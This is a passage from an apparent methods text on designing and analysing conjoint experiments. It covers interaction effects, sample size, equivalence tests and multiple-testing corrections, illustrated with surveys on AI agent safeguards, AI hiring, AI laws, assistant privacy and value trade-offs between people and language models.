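Some combinations are impossible. For example, an agent that acts without human approval can't also have the level "the person approving actions has read the test report". Others are only unusual, such as an untested agent that costs more than a tested one. Researchers often remove both kinds, but removing the unusual ones can make it harder to measure how attributes such as testing and price interact.

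Suppose a researcher leaves out agents with neither safeguard because no responsible vendor would sell one. The remaining combinations have utilities of 0.8 for the test alone, 1.0 for approval alone and 1.3 for both. The analyst would estimate 0.3 for the test and 0.5 for approval, which are their values when the other safeguard is present, but could not estimate the interaction. In the survey described by Mao and Kessels, the designers could not estimate how treatment type interacted with timing because they had excluded four unrealistic combinations, including curative treatments with the levels "after 5 years" and "after 20 years".

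Hainmueller and colleagues also excluded some profiles from their immigration experiment. For example, doctors and research scientists had to have at least two years of college. The effect of being a doctor instead of having a less skilled job therefore applies only to immigrants with enough education for both. This limitation is reasonable because respondents could hardly evaluate a doctor with no schooling.

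Ribeiro and colleagues mention that some analysts don't let an option with better attribute levels appear at a lower price than a worse competitor. In a safety survey, this restriction would make it harder to separate the effects of safeguards and price. It is better to keep unusual profiles and exclude only those that respondents cannot make sense of.

### Dividing the tasks among respondents

A design may contain more tasks than one person can answer. The health-care survey had 42 tasks, which its designers split into three blocks of 14, giving each respondent one block. Blocking is safe only if the comparison of interest is made within each block.

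Suppose one block contains all the tasks in which both agents have human approval, and another contains all those in which neither does. The test's estimated part-worth is 0.3 in the first block and 0.8 in the second. But different people answered the two blocks, and if the first group was less consistent, its part-worths would be smaller even if approval had no effect on how much people value the test. The researcher should put both kinds of task in every block and assign respondents to blocks at random.

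Louviere and colleagues warn of "version effects". A block with many high prices may make its respondents seem more sensitive to price. If every respondent gets a different set of tasks, the analyst can't tell these effects from real differences between people. This drawback of randomizing separately for each person matters mainly for individual part-worths, because the effects of particular sets largely average out across many respondents.

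### How many choices an interaction needs

A main effect is a difference between two averages. If N observations, each with variance σ², are split evenly between the two averages, each average has variance σ²/(N/2), and the difference has variance 4σ²/N. A two-factor interaction is a difference between two differences, so it uses four averages of N/4 observations each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, four times that of the main effect.

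The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same probability therefore requires four times the sample. An interaction half as large requires sixteen times the sample, because the ratio of the effect to its standard error is only a quarter of the main effect's.

For the invented buyers and fully randomized pairs, the logit's information matrix gives approximately these numbers of independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% level:

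| Effect | Size | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test, averaged over approval | 0.55 | 280 |
| Interaction of test and approval | −0.5 | 1,300 |
| The same interaction if it were half the size of the test's effect | −0.275 | 4,300 |

A more focused survey could detect the interaction of −0.5 with about 550 choices. In each task the agents would differ only in the test, and both or neither would have human approval. But the agents would never differ in price, so the analyst couldn't express any preferences in dollars. One agent would also be better in every task, and if nearly everyone chose it, the tasks would provide little information.

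Several choices from one person give less information than the same number from different people. The appendix to *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, adjusts for this by dividing the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With 12 tasks and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.55, so the 1,300 choices would take about 170 office buyers instead of 110. The study had an effective sample of about 700 choices, which was enough to detect main effects of about 7.5 percentage points or more. It could detect interactions only if they were about 15 points or more, so it would have missed those of 5 to 10.

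A sample that satisfies a rule of thumb can still be too small to detect interactions. *From Prompts to Preferences* gives one such rule from Bryan Orme of Sawtooth Software. In its basic form, a researcher multiplies the number of respondents by tasks per respondent and options per task, divides by the largest number of levels of any attribute, and aims for at least 500. For 12 tasks with two office agents each, 63 buyers would be enough. That sample would give a 96% chance of detecting the test's average effect but only about a 40% chance of detecting its interaction with approval, so a nonsignificant interaction would be very weak evidence that none exists.

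### Checking a design by simulation

These calculations depend on approximations, so researchers should also try out a design on simulated respondents before paying real ones. The procedure is short:

1. List the tasks exactly as respondents will see them, including exclusions and blocks.
2. Choose true part-worths, including the smallest interaction that would matter for the decision.
3. Calculate the choice probabilities for each task and draw a choice at random for each simulated respondent.
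4. Fit the planned model and save the estimates and their confidence intervals.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about a thousand times.

If the average estimate differs clearly from the true value, the design may alias some effects or the model may leave some out. The spread of the estimates shows their precision, and the share of confidence intervals that exclude zero shows the chance of detecting the effect. For the half fraction of office agents, the estimates for the log would center on 0.15 however many respondents the researcher simulated. Repeating the simulation with noisier answers and with buyers whose preferences differ is worthwhile because a design may work only under favorable assumptions.

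Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009) ran such a test in *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, using three two-level attributes. Each task offered one profile against a fixed alternative, and each of 500 simulated surveys had 480 choices. Two attributes had true coefficients of 0.50, and every pair of attributes had a true interaction of 0.25. With all eight profiles, the average estimates were 0.51 for those two attributes and about 0.25 for the interactions. With a half fraction (four of the eight profiles), the average estimates were about 0.15 for the two attributes, −0.10 for two of the interactions and 0.50 for the third.

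The 0.15 matches the estimate for the incident log only by coincidence. Here the analyst included the interactions in the model, but the data could determine only the difference between each main effect and the interaction aliased with it. The true difference was 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which the software split into 0.15 and −0.10. The wrong estimates also varied less across simulated surveys than the right ones, with a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.12, so a researcher who looked only at precision would have chosen the worse design.

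### Can a large sample make up for a poor design?

Carson and colleagues were responding to *Effect of Experimental Design on Choice-Based Conjoint Valuation Estimates* (Lusk and Norwood, 2005), which had reached a more reassuring conclusion. In its simulations, all the common designs gave unbiased estimates of willingness to pay. Random designs and designs that allowed for interactions were more precise than designs for main effects only, and a large sample could make up for a poor design. Some researchers later chose random designs because of these results.

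The critics first objected that the simulations had hardly tested interactions. The rankings of the 27 profiles under the two supposedly nonlinear utility functions had correlations of 0.997 and 0.926 with the ranking under the linear function. Lusk and Norwood also measured willingness to pay at a point where the squared term and the interaction canceled out exactly, so a design could have misestimated both by the same proportion and still produced the correct willingness to pay.

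Carson and colleagues also objected to how Lusk and Norwood had simulated random designs. Each of the 500 repetitions drew a new design, so errors in different directions averaged out, whereas a researcher who uses one random design for the whole survey gets no such averaging. Carson and colleagues examined three individual random designs. One was slightly better than the main-effects design, one was slightly worse, and the third gave willingness-to-pay estimates with a standard deviation 36% larger. With the third design, 4.6% of the estimates were at least 50% too high, compared with 1.4% for the main-effects design.

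The critics are right about bias. A larger sample makes up for inefficiency, as they accept, but it can't separate effects that always vary together. Their case against random designs is weaker. They compared the designs using a linear utility function, which suits a main-effects design, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better at finding interactions. Their warning about drawing one design applies to a survey that gives everyone the same random tasks. Political scientists now usually have a computer draw new profiles for each respondent, so a single survey averages over hundreds of designs. The critics acknowledged this option in a footnote, but it was not typical in economics at the time, and they noted that it makes differences between people harder to estimate.

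### When the design changes the answers

All these calculations assume that people would answer the same way whichever design they saw. Ribeiro and colleagues tested that assumption in four choice experiments about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza, with members of an Australian web panel. For each topic, they created 32 or 33 designs and randomly assigned about 50 people to each design.

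They then checked whether a single set of part-worths could explain every choice a person made, with no random part. This is possible, for example, if someone always chooses the cheapest flight. Some people do care about only one thing, but because the researchers assigned designs at random, such people should be equally common in every group. Some designs also make perfect consistency more likely because they give people fewer chances to contradict themselves. The researchers accounted for this by calculating how often random answers would look perfectly consistent under each design.

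Perfectly consistent answers were still less common when there were more tasks. In the carbon-tax and solar-panel experiments, they were more common when the options in a task differed on more attributes. The researchers suspect that such tasks make it easier to use a simple rule. For example, if exactly one of two office agents has an independent test in every task, a buyer can always pick that one and ignore the other attributes.

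The evidence is suggestive but uneven. For flights and pizza, the number of differing attributes had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for random answers, and most of the differences between named types of design also lost significance. Perfect consistency is also only an indirect sign that someone used a simple rule. But the finding fits with an earlier comparison of 44 designs that the paper reviews, in which statistically more efficient designs produced noisier answers. That noise can easily cancel the gain in calculated efficiency. If a design makes people 10% less consistent, all the part-worths shrink by 10%, and the researcher needs about 23% more respondents to make up for it.

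Letting agents share levels in some tasks may reduce this problem as well as reveal interactions. A buyer who always looks for the test has to consider another attribute when both agents have it. This overlap can also influence answers. The same review describes an experiment in which people became more sensitive to the remaining attributes when options matched on one. A pilot that randomly assigns buyers to tasks with more or less overlap would show whether overlap changes the estimated value of the safeguards.

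## Testing whether an interaction is there and whether it matters

Suppose an analyst uses the office-agent survey to estimate the interaction between the independent test and human approval, and gets −$6 a month with a standard error of $5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$16 to $4, which includes both zero and −$12.50, the true value for the invented buyers. The data are too imprecise to distinguish a large overlap from none, so the analyst would not be justified in reporting that the two safeguards don't interact.

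To avoid this mistake, researchers need to decide before the survey how large an interaction would have to be to matter. A sensible order of work is:

1. Name the few interactions that theory predicts, with their signs. For the office agents, this is a negative interaction between the test and human approval, because both may prevent the same mistakes.
2. Fix a size below which nobody would act on the interaction. If vendors change their prices in steps of $5, for example, an interaction smaller than $5 a month is negligible.
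3. Register the predictions, the bound, the model and the rule for ending data collection.
4. Estimate the interaction, and compare its confidence interval with both zero and the bound.
5. Check the result on a second scale, since the shape of the logit curve can create or hide an interaction in choice probabilities.

Registration matters because an analyst who picks the bound after seeing the results can always choose one slightly wider than the confidence interval. An analyst who has tested fifteen pairs of attributes can also present whichever pair was significant as the one theory predicted.

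The plan should state when data collection will end, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. If an analyst tests a nonexistent interaction at the 5% level after each fifth of the sample, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) replaces ordinary confidence intervals with confidence sequences, which in large samples have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. Researchers can then check the results after every respondent and stop whenever they like. A researcher who may need to show that an interaction is negligible can stop when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. Molitor and colleagues report that the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and that the average reduction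 in sample size was often more than a quarter.

### Showing that an interaction is negligible

In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes that the interaction is zero and needs evidence to reject that assumption. In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes that the interaction is at least as large as the bound and needs evidence to reject that instead. With a bound of $5, this takes two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out an interaction of −$5 or lower, and the other whether they rule out $5 or higher. The analyst concludes that the interaction is negligible only if both tests reject:

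(estimate + 5) / standard error > 1.645 and (estimate − 5) / standard error < −1.645

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −$5 and $5. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. The true interaction can't be beyond both bounds at once, so the chance of wrongly calling it negligible is at most 5%.

Comparing an estimate with both zero and the bound can lead to four conclusions, shown here with invented results:

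| Estimate (standard error) | 90% confidence interval | Significant at 5%? | Within ±$5? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$12.50 ($2) | −$15.80 to −$9.20 | Yes | No | Large enough to matter |
| −$3 ($1) | −$4.60 to −$1.40 | Yes | Yes | Real but negligible |
| $1 ($2) | −$2.30 to $4.30 | No | Yes | Negligible |
| −$6 ($5) | −$14.20 to $2.20 | No | No | Undecided |

The last row is the analyst's result from the beginning of this section. Showing that an interaction is negligible usually takes a large sample. If there were no interaction, the analyst would need about 8,900 choices for an 80% chance of showing that any interaction was smaller than $5, compared with 1,300 to detect the invented buyers' interaction of −$12.50.

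### Do job seekers value an appeal more when errors are common?

Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt used equivalence tests in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, published in September 2026. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through the online panel Prolific and asked each to choose eight times between two AI hiring systems that might evaluate them. They publicly posted their hypotheses, models and equivalence bound before examining the data.

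The systems differed in six attributes. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four attributes were each present or absent: a meaningful explanation of the decision, the option of a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), human review after a rejection (the appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

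The researchers wanted to know why applicants care about procedure. If applicants value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more to them when the system makes more mistakes. If they value it as a sign of respect, or because they want a say in decisions about them, its value need not depend on the error rate. The researchers made the same comparison for human involvement, the opt-out and the audit, but thought the appeal was the clearest case because it can directly reverse a wrongful rejection. They set the bound for a negligible change in an attribute's effect at ±5 percentage points.

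All figures in this table are percentage points of choice probability from the linear model. "Human involvement" combines the two versions in which a human decides.

| Attribute | Average effect | Change in effect when errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
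| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |

Reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points, about as much as involving a human. Although respondents cared about errors, they did not value an appeal more when errors were more common. Offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 points on average. If that effect were strictly proportional to the number of wrongful rejections, it would be about 8 points at a 10% error rate and 23 at 30%. The estimated effect was only 0.1 points larger at 30% than at 10%, and the confidence interval excludes a difference above about 2 points.

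The result for the audit is less convincing because the researchers used the same bound of ±5 points for every attribute. Five points is a third of the appeal's average effect but almost three-quarters of the audit's, so the audit's effect could have doubled between the lowest and highest error rates and still passed the test. The actual interval is narrower than the bound, but it still allows an increase of about half. With a stricter bound of ±3 points, the appeal and the opt-out still passed, but the audit and the explanation narrowly failed.

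Human involvement failed the test, but its change wasn't necessarily large enough to matter. The interval crosses −5, so the true change could be on either side of that bound. Human involvement also seemed to lose value as errors became more common, which is the opposite of what the error-correction theory predicts.

### Two results that depended on the model

The apparent fall in the value of human involvement was highly significant in the linear model (p < 0.001) but not significant in the logit (p = 0.21). An appeal also appeared to be worth 2.5 points more in the linear model when a human was already involved (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.7), but this interaction was not significant in the logit (p = 0.31). The researchers had predicted it because they expected an appeal to be more useful when a human has the authority to act on it. They had also predicted a corresponding interaction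 for the opt-out, but it was almost exactly zero in the linear model.

The shape of the curve can explain much of both linear results. Two-thirds of the systems in the survey involved a human, so a system without one was usually less likely to be chosen than its rival. A high error rate made it even less likely to be chosen, and on that flatter part of the curve, adding a human changes fewer choices. In a calculation with purely additive utilities, set to match the study's main effects, human involvement has an effect of about 28, 29 and 25 points at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, compared with observed effects of 28.5, 28.9 and 23.9. In the same calculation, the effect of an appeal is nearly 2 points larger with a human than without, although the utilities contain no interaction.

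Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt are right not to conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise, and they call the support for their prediction about appeals partial. The main result about appeals and errors does not have this problem, because neither model shows an interaction between them. The interaction between appeals and human involvement is too small to affect most decisions. Even in the linear model, an appeal is worth about 14 points without a human and 16 with one, so applicants want one either way.

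### What the experiment shows about procedure

The researchers conclude that their results count against a simple error-correction theory and are consistent with applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. On this view, an employer can't make up for removing the right to appeal just by pointing out that its system has become more accurate. The results also give regulators no reason, within the range of error rates tested, to require appeals only for the least accurate systems.

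The evidence that applicants value procedure for its own sake is weaker than the evidence that the appeal's effect stayed constant. The survey described an appeal as available but didn't include how often appeals succeeded. As Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt point out, applicants may have trusted appeals less when the company's system made more errors. That lower trust could have offset the greater need for appeals. Applicants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested.

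Respondents may instead have counted the good features of each system without working out how many mistakes an appeal would correct. This shortcut would produce additive choices whatever their reasons for wanting an appeal. A follow-up could separate these explanations by stating the appeal's success rate. If applicants mainly want errors corrected, they should value an appeal that reverses 80% of wrongful rejections much more than one that reverses 10%.

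In an exploratory comparison, respondents preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed, by 3.0 points. Only the first arrangement lets the human notice a good applicant whom the AI would reject, so if people want errors corrected, its advantage should grow with the error rate. The estimated growth was 0.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 3.6, so the advantage could have doubled or almost disappeared.

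The features in the survey also required no effort from respondents, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort. Someone who would choose an appeal option in a survey might not bother to file an appeal when errors are rare. The respondents were not a representative sample of job seekers, and they couldn't reject both systems.

### Searching for interactions nobody predicted

Researchers often want to test interactions they did not register. A design with six three-level attributes has 60 two-factor interaction parameters. If all 60 were zero and the analyst ran independent tests of each at the 5% level, three would be significant on average, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 95%.

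The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each interaction needs a p-value below 0.00083. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but an analyst then needs about 2.2 times as many choices to detect the same interaction. The Holm correction gives the same protection with fewer missed effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It works well when researchers will test the findings again.

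These corrections don't help if the analyst uses the wrong scale. The hiring researchers explored how human involvement interacted with all four procedural features. In the linear model, the interactions with the appeal, the explanation and the audit remained significant after a Holm correction. In the logit model, none did. The smallest of the four p-values was 0.036, for the audit, and Holm would have required 0.0125.

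Egami and Imai estimate all the interactions in a single regression rather than testing them one by one, with a penalty that shrinks small differences to zero. If two levels of an attribute have similar main effects and similar interactions, the method merges them. In the Ugandan election experiment, it reduced the seven types of candidate record to three. To check how stable the results were, they repeated the procedure on 5,000 random resamples and kept the interactions that appeared in at least 90% of them.

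This analysis found an interaction that the original study had not discussed. Promising better education instead of jobs raised a candidate's support by 2.3 points on average, but made almost no difference for a member of parliament without a good record. The 90% threshold measures stability and is not an error rate. Egami and Imai say they do not control the chance of a false positive somewhere in the search. They suggest a safer version, selecting interactions using part of the data and estimating them using the rest.

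Adding every interaction to an ordinary logit can produce too many false positives. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, simulated surveys with 5,000 answers in which one attribute had no effect. They tested its main effect and all its interactions together at the 5% level. The test found a false effect 7% of the time with five other attributes in the model and 34% of the time with twelve. Standard logit p-values are reliable only when there are few coefficients relative to the number of answers, which is no longer true when each attribute has several levels and the model includes every pairwise interaction.

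Their alternative relies on a computer having assigned the attributes at random. The analyst first fits a machine-learning model with interactions and calculates how much an attribute seems to matter, counting both its main effect and its interactions. The analyst then redraws that attribute at random for every profile, leaves the answers and the other attributes unchanged, and repeats the calculation. After perhaps 2,000 redraws, the p-value is roughly the share of redraws in which the attribute seemed to matter at least as much as in the real data. If the attribute has no effect, the real data are one more random draw, so the chance of a false positive at the 5% level is at most 5% for any sample size, even if the model is wrong.

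In simulations with 3,000 choices, this test was about 20 percentage points more likely than a test of the AMCE to detect an attribute's effect when interactions accounted for around 30% of the explained variation. When there were no interactions, it was about 3 points less likely. Ham and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which a congressional candidate's gender had an average effect close to zero. Their test gave a p-value of about 0.03, and the largest interactions involved the candidate's party. But they had used data on presidential candidates to choose which interaction to emphasize. When they emphasized the second-strongest option instead, the p-value rose to 0.078.

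A significant result from this test shows that an attribute matters in some way, but not that it interacts with another. In the office agents example, the independent test attribute would easily produce a significant result through its main effect alone. The method is more useful for an attribute whose average effect hides disagreement, such as an incident log that most buyers want and a minority strongly oppose.

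Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, address a different kind of interaction, between an attribute and something that is the same for both profiles in a task, such as the respondent's age or the question's wording. They train a neural network to predict choices from the differences between the two profiles, then compare its average predictions with and without a particular context. They compute confidence intervals by resampling.

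They compared this method with five others on simulated surveys of 2,000 people, in which 15% of answers were deliberately wrong. Unless nearly all the interactions were zero, plain linear regression produced the most false positives and missed the fewest real interactions. LassoPlus, a Bayesian method that shrinks small effects, produced the fewest false positives but missed many real interactions. The neural network and linear regression with a Bonferroni correction best balanced these two kinds of error. When 95% of the possible interactions were zero, every method missed a larger share of the real ones. The simulations also left out very small effects, which are the hardest to find. The Bonferroni correction seems the better starting point for a researcher with little machine learning experience. The neural network has not been shown to work for interactions between two attributes of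 the same profile, such as testing and human approval.

### Does the interaction change the decision?

Suppose an office is about to buy an agent with human approval, and the vendor offers an independently tested version for an extra $10 a month. Alongside human approval, the test is worth only $7.50 a month, so the office would pay $2.50 a month more than it gains. If the office relied on the test's main effect, worth $13.75 a month, it would wrongly conclude that the tested version is worth buying.

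The vendor would make the corresponding mistake if it used the average. It would expect 54% of the invented buyers to choose the tested version at the higher price, but only 47.5% would.

When half of the surveyed agents have human approval, the value of the test alongside approval equals its average value plus half of the interaction:

$13.75 + ½ × (−$12.50) = $7.50

At a surcharge of $10, the interaction changes the decision only if it is below −$7.50, the value at which the result is exactly $10. At $5, the test is worth buying on either figure, and at $15 it is too expensive on either. The same interaction, with the same p-value, can therefore change the decision at one price but not at another.

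The analyst should therefore check whether the test is worth less than $10 alongside human approval, not only whether the interaction differs from zero. With the 1,300 choices that usually suffice to detect the interaction, the 95% confidence interval for the test's value alongside approval would typically run from about $1 to $14. It would take about 17,000 choices to have an 80% chance of showing that the value is below $10.

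A survey designed for this one decision could be much smaller. In every task, both agents would have human approval, and one would also have the test and cost $10 more. About 3,100 choices would then give the same 80% chance, but the results would not show what buyers would do at another price. That is still too much research for a single office, which would lose only $2.50 a month by choosing wrongly, but it could be worthwhile for a vendor setting the price for thousands of offices.

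## What citizens and users have chosen so far

In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries chose between hypothetical AI laws in an online survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. The laws varied in three attributes: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents compared three pairs of laws about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

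Respondents chose laws aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than laws aimed at innovation. The gap was 12 points for the workplace and policing, and 14 for warfare. These figures understate how often people chose safety over innovation when a pair offered both. In about 43% of pairs, both laws had the same aim and differed only in other features, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. An overall gap of 12.5 points means that in the remaining pairs, about 61% of respondents chose the safety law and 39% the innovation law.

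The countries differed widely. The table gives each effect in percentage points, and a dagger marks effects that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | −5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | −5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | −2.8 | 0.4† |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 3.0† | 7.0 |
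| Brazil | 9.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | −1.6† | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3† | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | −2.9 | 2.9 |

The average of 12.5 points counts every country about equally, since each had roughly 2,000 respondents. Weighting the countries by population would lower the average to about 5 points, because nearly 80% of their inhabitants live in China or India. The safety effects in those two countries are significant only without the survey weights. In India, the weights make estimates much less precise because they compensate for a shortage of less educated respondents by counting some people up to 17 times.

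Careless answers could also make a country's preferences look weak. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed an attention check, compared with 62% in the UK. But even if everyone who failed had answered at random, the safety effect among the rest would be about 6 points in India and 36 in the UK. Carelessness is an even worse explanation for China, because respondents there had the strongest preference for government rules. Who developed the law mattered about eight times as much to them as its aim, while the aim mattered about four times as much as the developer to British respondents.

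The overall preference for government rules is less secure than it looks in the table. It was 4.0 points stronger when a topic came second in the survey than when it came first, and 2.9 points stronger when it came third. Since the overall effect was 2.9 points, the preference must have been only about half a point in the first topic respondents saw. Earlier tasks seem to have influenced later answers, which violates one of the conditions for interpreting an AMCE. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

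People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. In an exploratory comparison, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a safety preference 8.5 points weaker than people with none of these. Their preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. But high education and high income were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples, so these differences may partly reflect where respondents live.

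Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy is often out of line with what citizens want, especially the American combination of innovation, self-regulation and national rules. That combination had the lowest predicted support of the eight possible, at 41%, compared with 59% for international safety rules made by governments. But respondents also rated each law from 1 to 7, and even the least popular combination would average about 4.5, above the midpoint. Because safety and innovation were levels of the same attribute, the survey can't measure how much innovation people would give up for safety.

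### Does safety count for more when governments make the rules?

When Lundgren and Tallberg added two-way interactions to their regression, the effect of a safety aim was 1.3 points larger for laws made by governments than for laws made by firms (about 13 points instead of 12, p = 0.077). People would show this kind of positive interaction if they believed that governments take safety seriously but companies only promise to.

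They then added the three-way interaction, and the safety-government term rose to 2.3 points and became significant (p = 0.027). National laws are the reference level in that model, so the term now measures the interaction for national laws alone and is not stronger evidence for the same effect. For international laws the interaction is only 0.4 points, and the average of the two is again about 1.3. The difference between national and international laws was not significant (p = 0.20). The 2.3-point estimate would also not be significant after a Holm correction for the model's four interaction terms, which would require a p-value below 0.0125.

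An interaction of 1.3 points hardly affects predictions of which laws people would support. Leaving it out changes the predicted support for each of the eight combinations by about a third of a point. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, so it would pass an equivalence test with a bound of ±3, although Lundgren and Tallberg did not register a hypothesis about it. The shape of the logit curve matters little here because predicted support stays between 41% and 59%, where the curve is nearly straight.

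The interaction is larger relative to respondents' weak preference for government rules, which was about 3.5 points when the aim was safety and 2.2 points when it was innovation. A campaigner for public oversight might care about that difference, but a legislator deciding whether to prioritize safety could ignore it.

We can't tell from this result whether two safeguards overlap, because only one attribute concerned safety. Another described who would make the law, not what it would require. The estimate also averages over seven countries with very different attitudes to government, so a positive interaction in one could cancel a negative one in another.

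In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) used a conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China to examine how economic and ethical concerns might interact when people decide whether to restrict or ban an AI system. For example, a workplace system might raise productivity and lead to more hiring but report on workers without their consent, while another might ask for consent but replace the workers. Both economic and ethical attributes had strong effects, and the weight people gave to ethical concerns relative to economic ones when considering a ban varied considerably by country.

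Finding that people accept monitoring in exchange for jobs would not by itself show that the two interact. If monitoring without consent lowered a system's utility by 1.0 and new jobs raised it by 1.2 (invented numbers), the jobs would outweigh the monitoring even though the two effects only add up. Before treating consent rules and job protection as separate policies, a government would need to know whether people mind the monitoring itself less when the system creates jobs.

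### What users would pay for privacy

Users of AI assistants can act on some of their preferences by choosing a different plan. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI assistants' answers. In each of six tasks, respondents chose between two plans or neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether humans review conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

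Using a conditional logit, Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Zou reports no confidence intervals, but with about 12,000 choice tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between $11.20 and $2.97. The smaller differences are harder to judge. Public debate, by contrast, has paid more attention to training than to human review.

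The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 when the task was not sensitive to $15.24 when it was highly sensitive, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same. The change seems specific to privacy, because all three values should have risen if people had only cared less about price in sensitive tasks.

However, the tasks came from each respondent's own activities, and respondents judged for themselves how sensitive each task was. People who call many of their tasks sensitive may also care more about privacy in general. The split therefore mixes differences between tasks with differences between people. Comparing the same person's choices in sensitive and ordinary tasks would separate the two.

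Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimation so that the dollar values would describe people who would choose some plan. This can bias the values unless everyone has the same tastes and the logit is correct. For example, some users may reject any plan that allows human review. When both plans allow it, these users choose neither and their answers are dropped, which could make the estimated value of avoiding human review too low. The results also can't be used to predict how many people would stop using assistants if every company introduced human review.

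The model contains no interactions between attributes, so the estimated value of having all three protections, $20.63 a month, is the sum of their separate values. A user who mainly fears that other people will learn their secrets might care less about whether conversations are used for training if no human reads them, which would make these two protections substitutes. Zou varied the attributes independently, so the existing data could be used to test this.

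Companies can also use human review to detect misuse, so users' dislike of it is a drawback of a possible safety measure. In the AI hiring experiment, by contrast, human involvement was among the features that applicants valued most. These results are compatible because the human's role differs: a recruiter may correct the AI's mistake, while a reviewer reads something the user thought was private. A survey attribute called "human oversight" would combine these two roles.

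### Choosing one value over another

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,649 American adults by researchers at Kera Health Platforms, a health technology company. Participants judged what an assistant should do in ten situations where two values conflicted, one for each pair among safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Everyone saw each situation twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and the researchers analyzed only consistent answers. People were consistent 79% of the time.

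The researchers also gave the same situations to 27 language models, using 21 wordings of each. They kept 23 models that answered consistently enough to compare with people. Four of the situations show how far the two groups differed:

| Situation | Most common choice among people | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a drone with more range and payload, for disaster relief | Help as requested (autonomy) | 55% | 14% |
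| A writer wants a satirical sketch that uses male stereotypes | Write it as requested (autonomy) | 74% | 30% |
| A patient without a doctor wants a schedule for stopping an antidepressant | Explain the risks and point to affordable care (safety) | 57% | 92% |
| A cancer patient wants to replace chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | State the evidence before helping (honesty) | 62% | 99% |

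Safety came first for 33% of people, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. Neither autonomy nor helpfulness had the largest weight in any model, and Mitic and colleagues conclude that models poorly serve the 37% of people who put one of these two values first. In five of the six model families, the weight on autonomy was lower in the newest version than in the oldest. The newest models in the audit included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which companies have since replaced, so the model results may not describe current assistants.

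One of their measures makes models look more alike than they are. A value counts as fully covered only if some model puts more than half of its total weight on it. Each value appears in only four of the ten situations, so a model that answered consistently and chose safety whenever it was an option would give safety a weight of 40%. The highest weight any model gave safety was 39.4%. This limit does not affect the finding that no model puts autonomy first.

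The study can't show how values interact because each option stands for a single value. Respondents chose between safety and honesty but never saw an assistant with both or neither. Asking them in the abstract whether honesty or safety matters more wouldn't show interactions either, and they would have to imagine how much of each was at stake.

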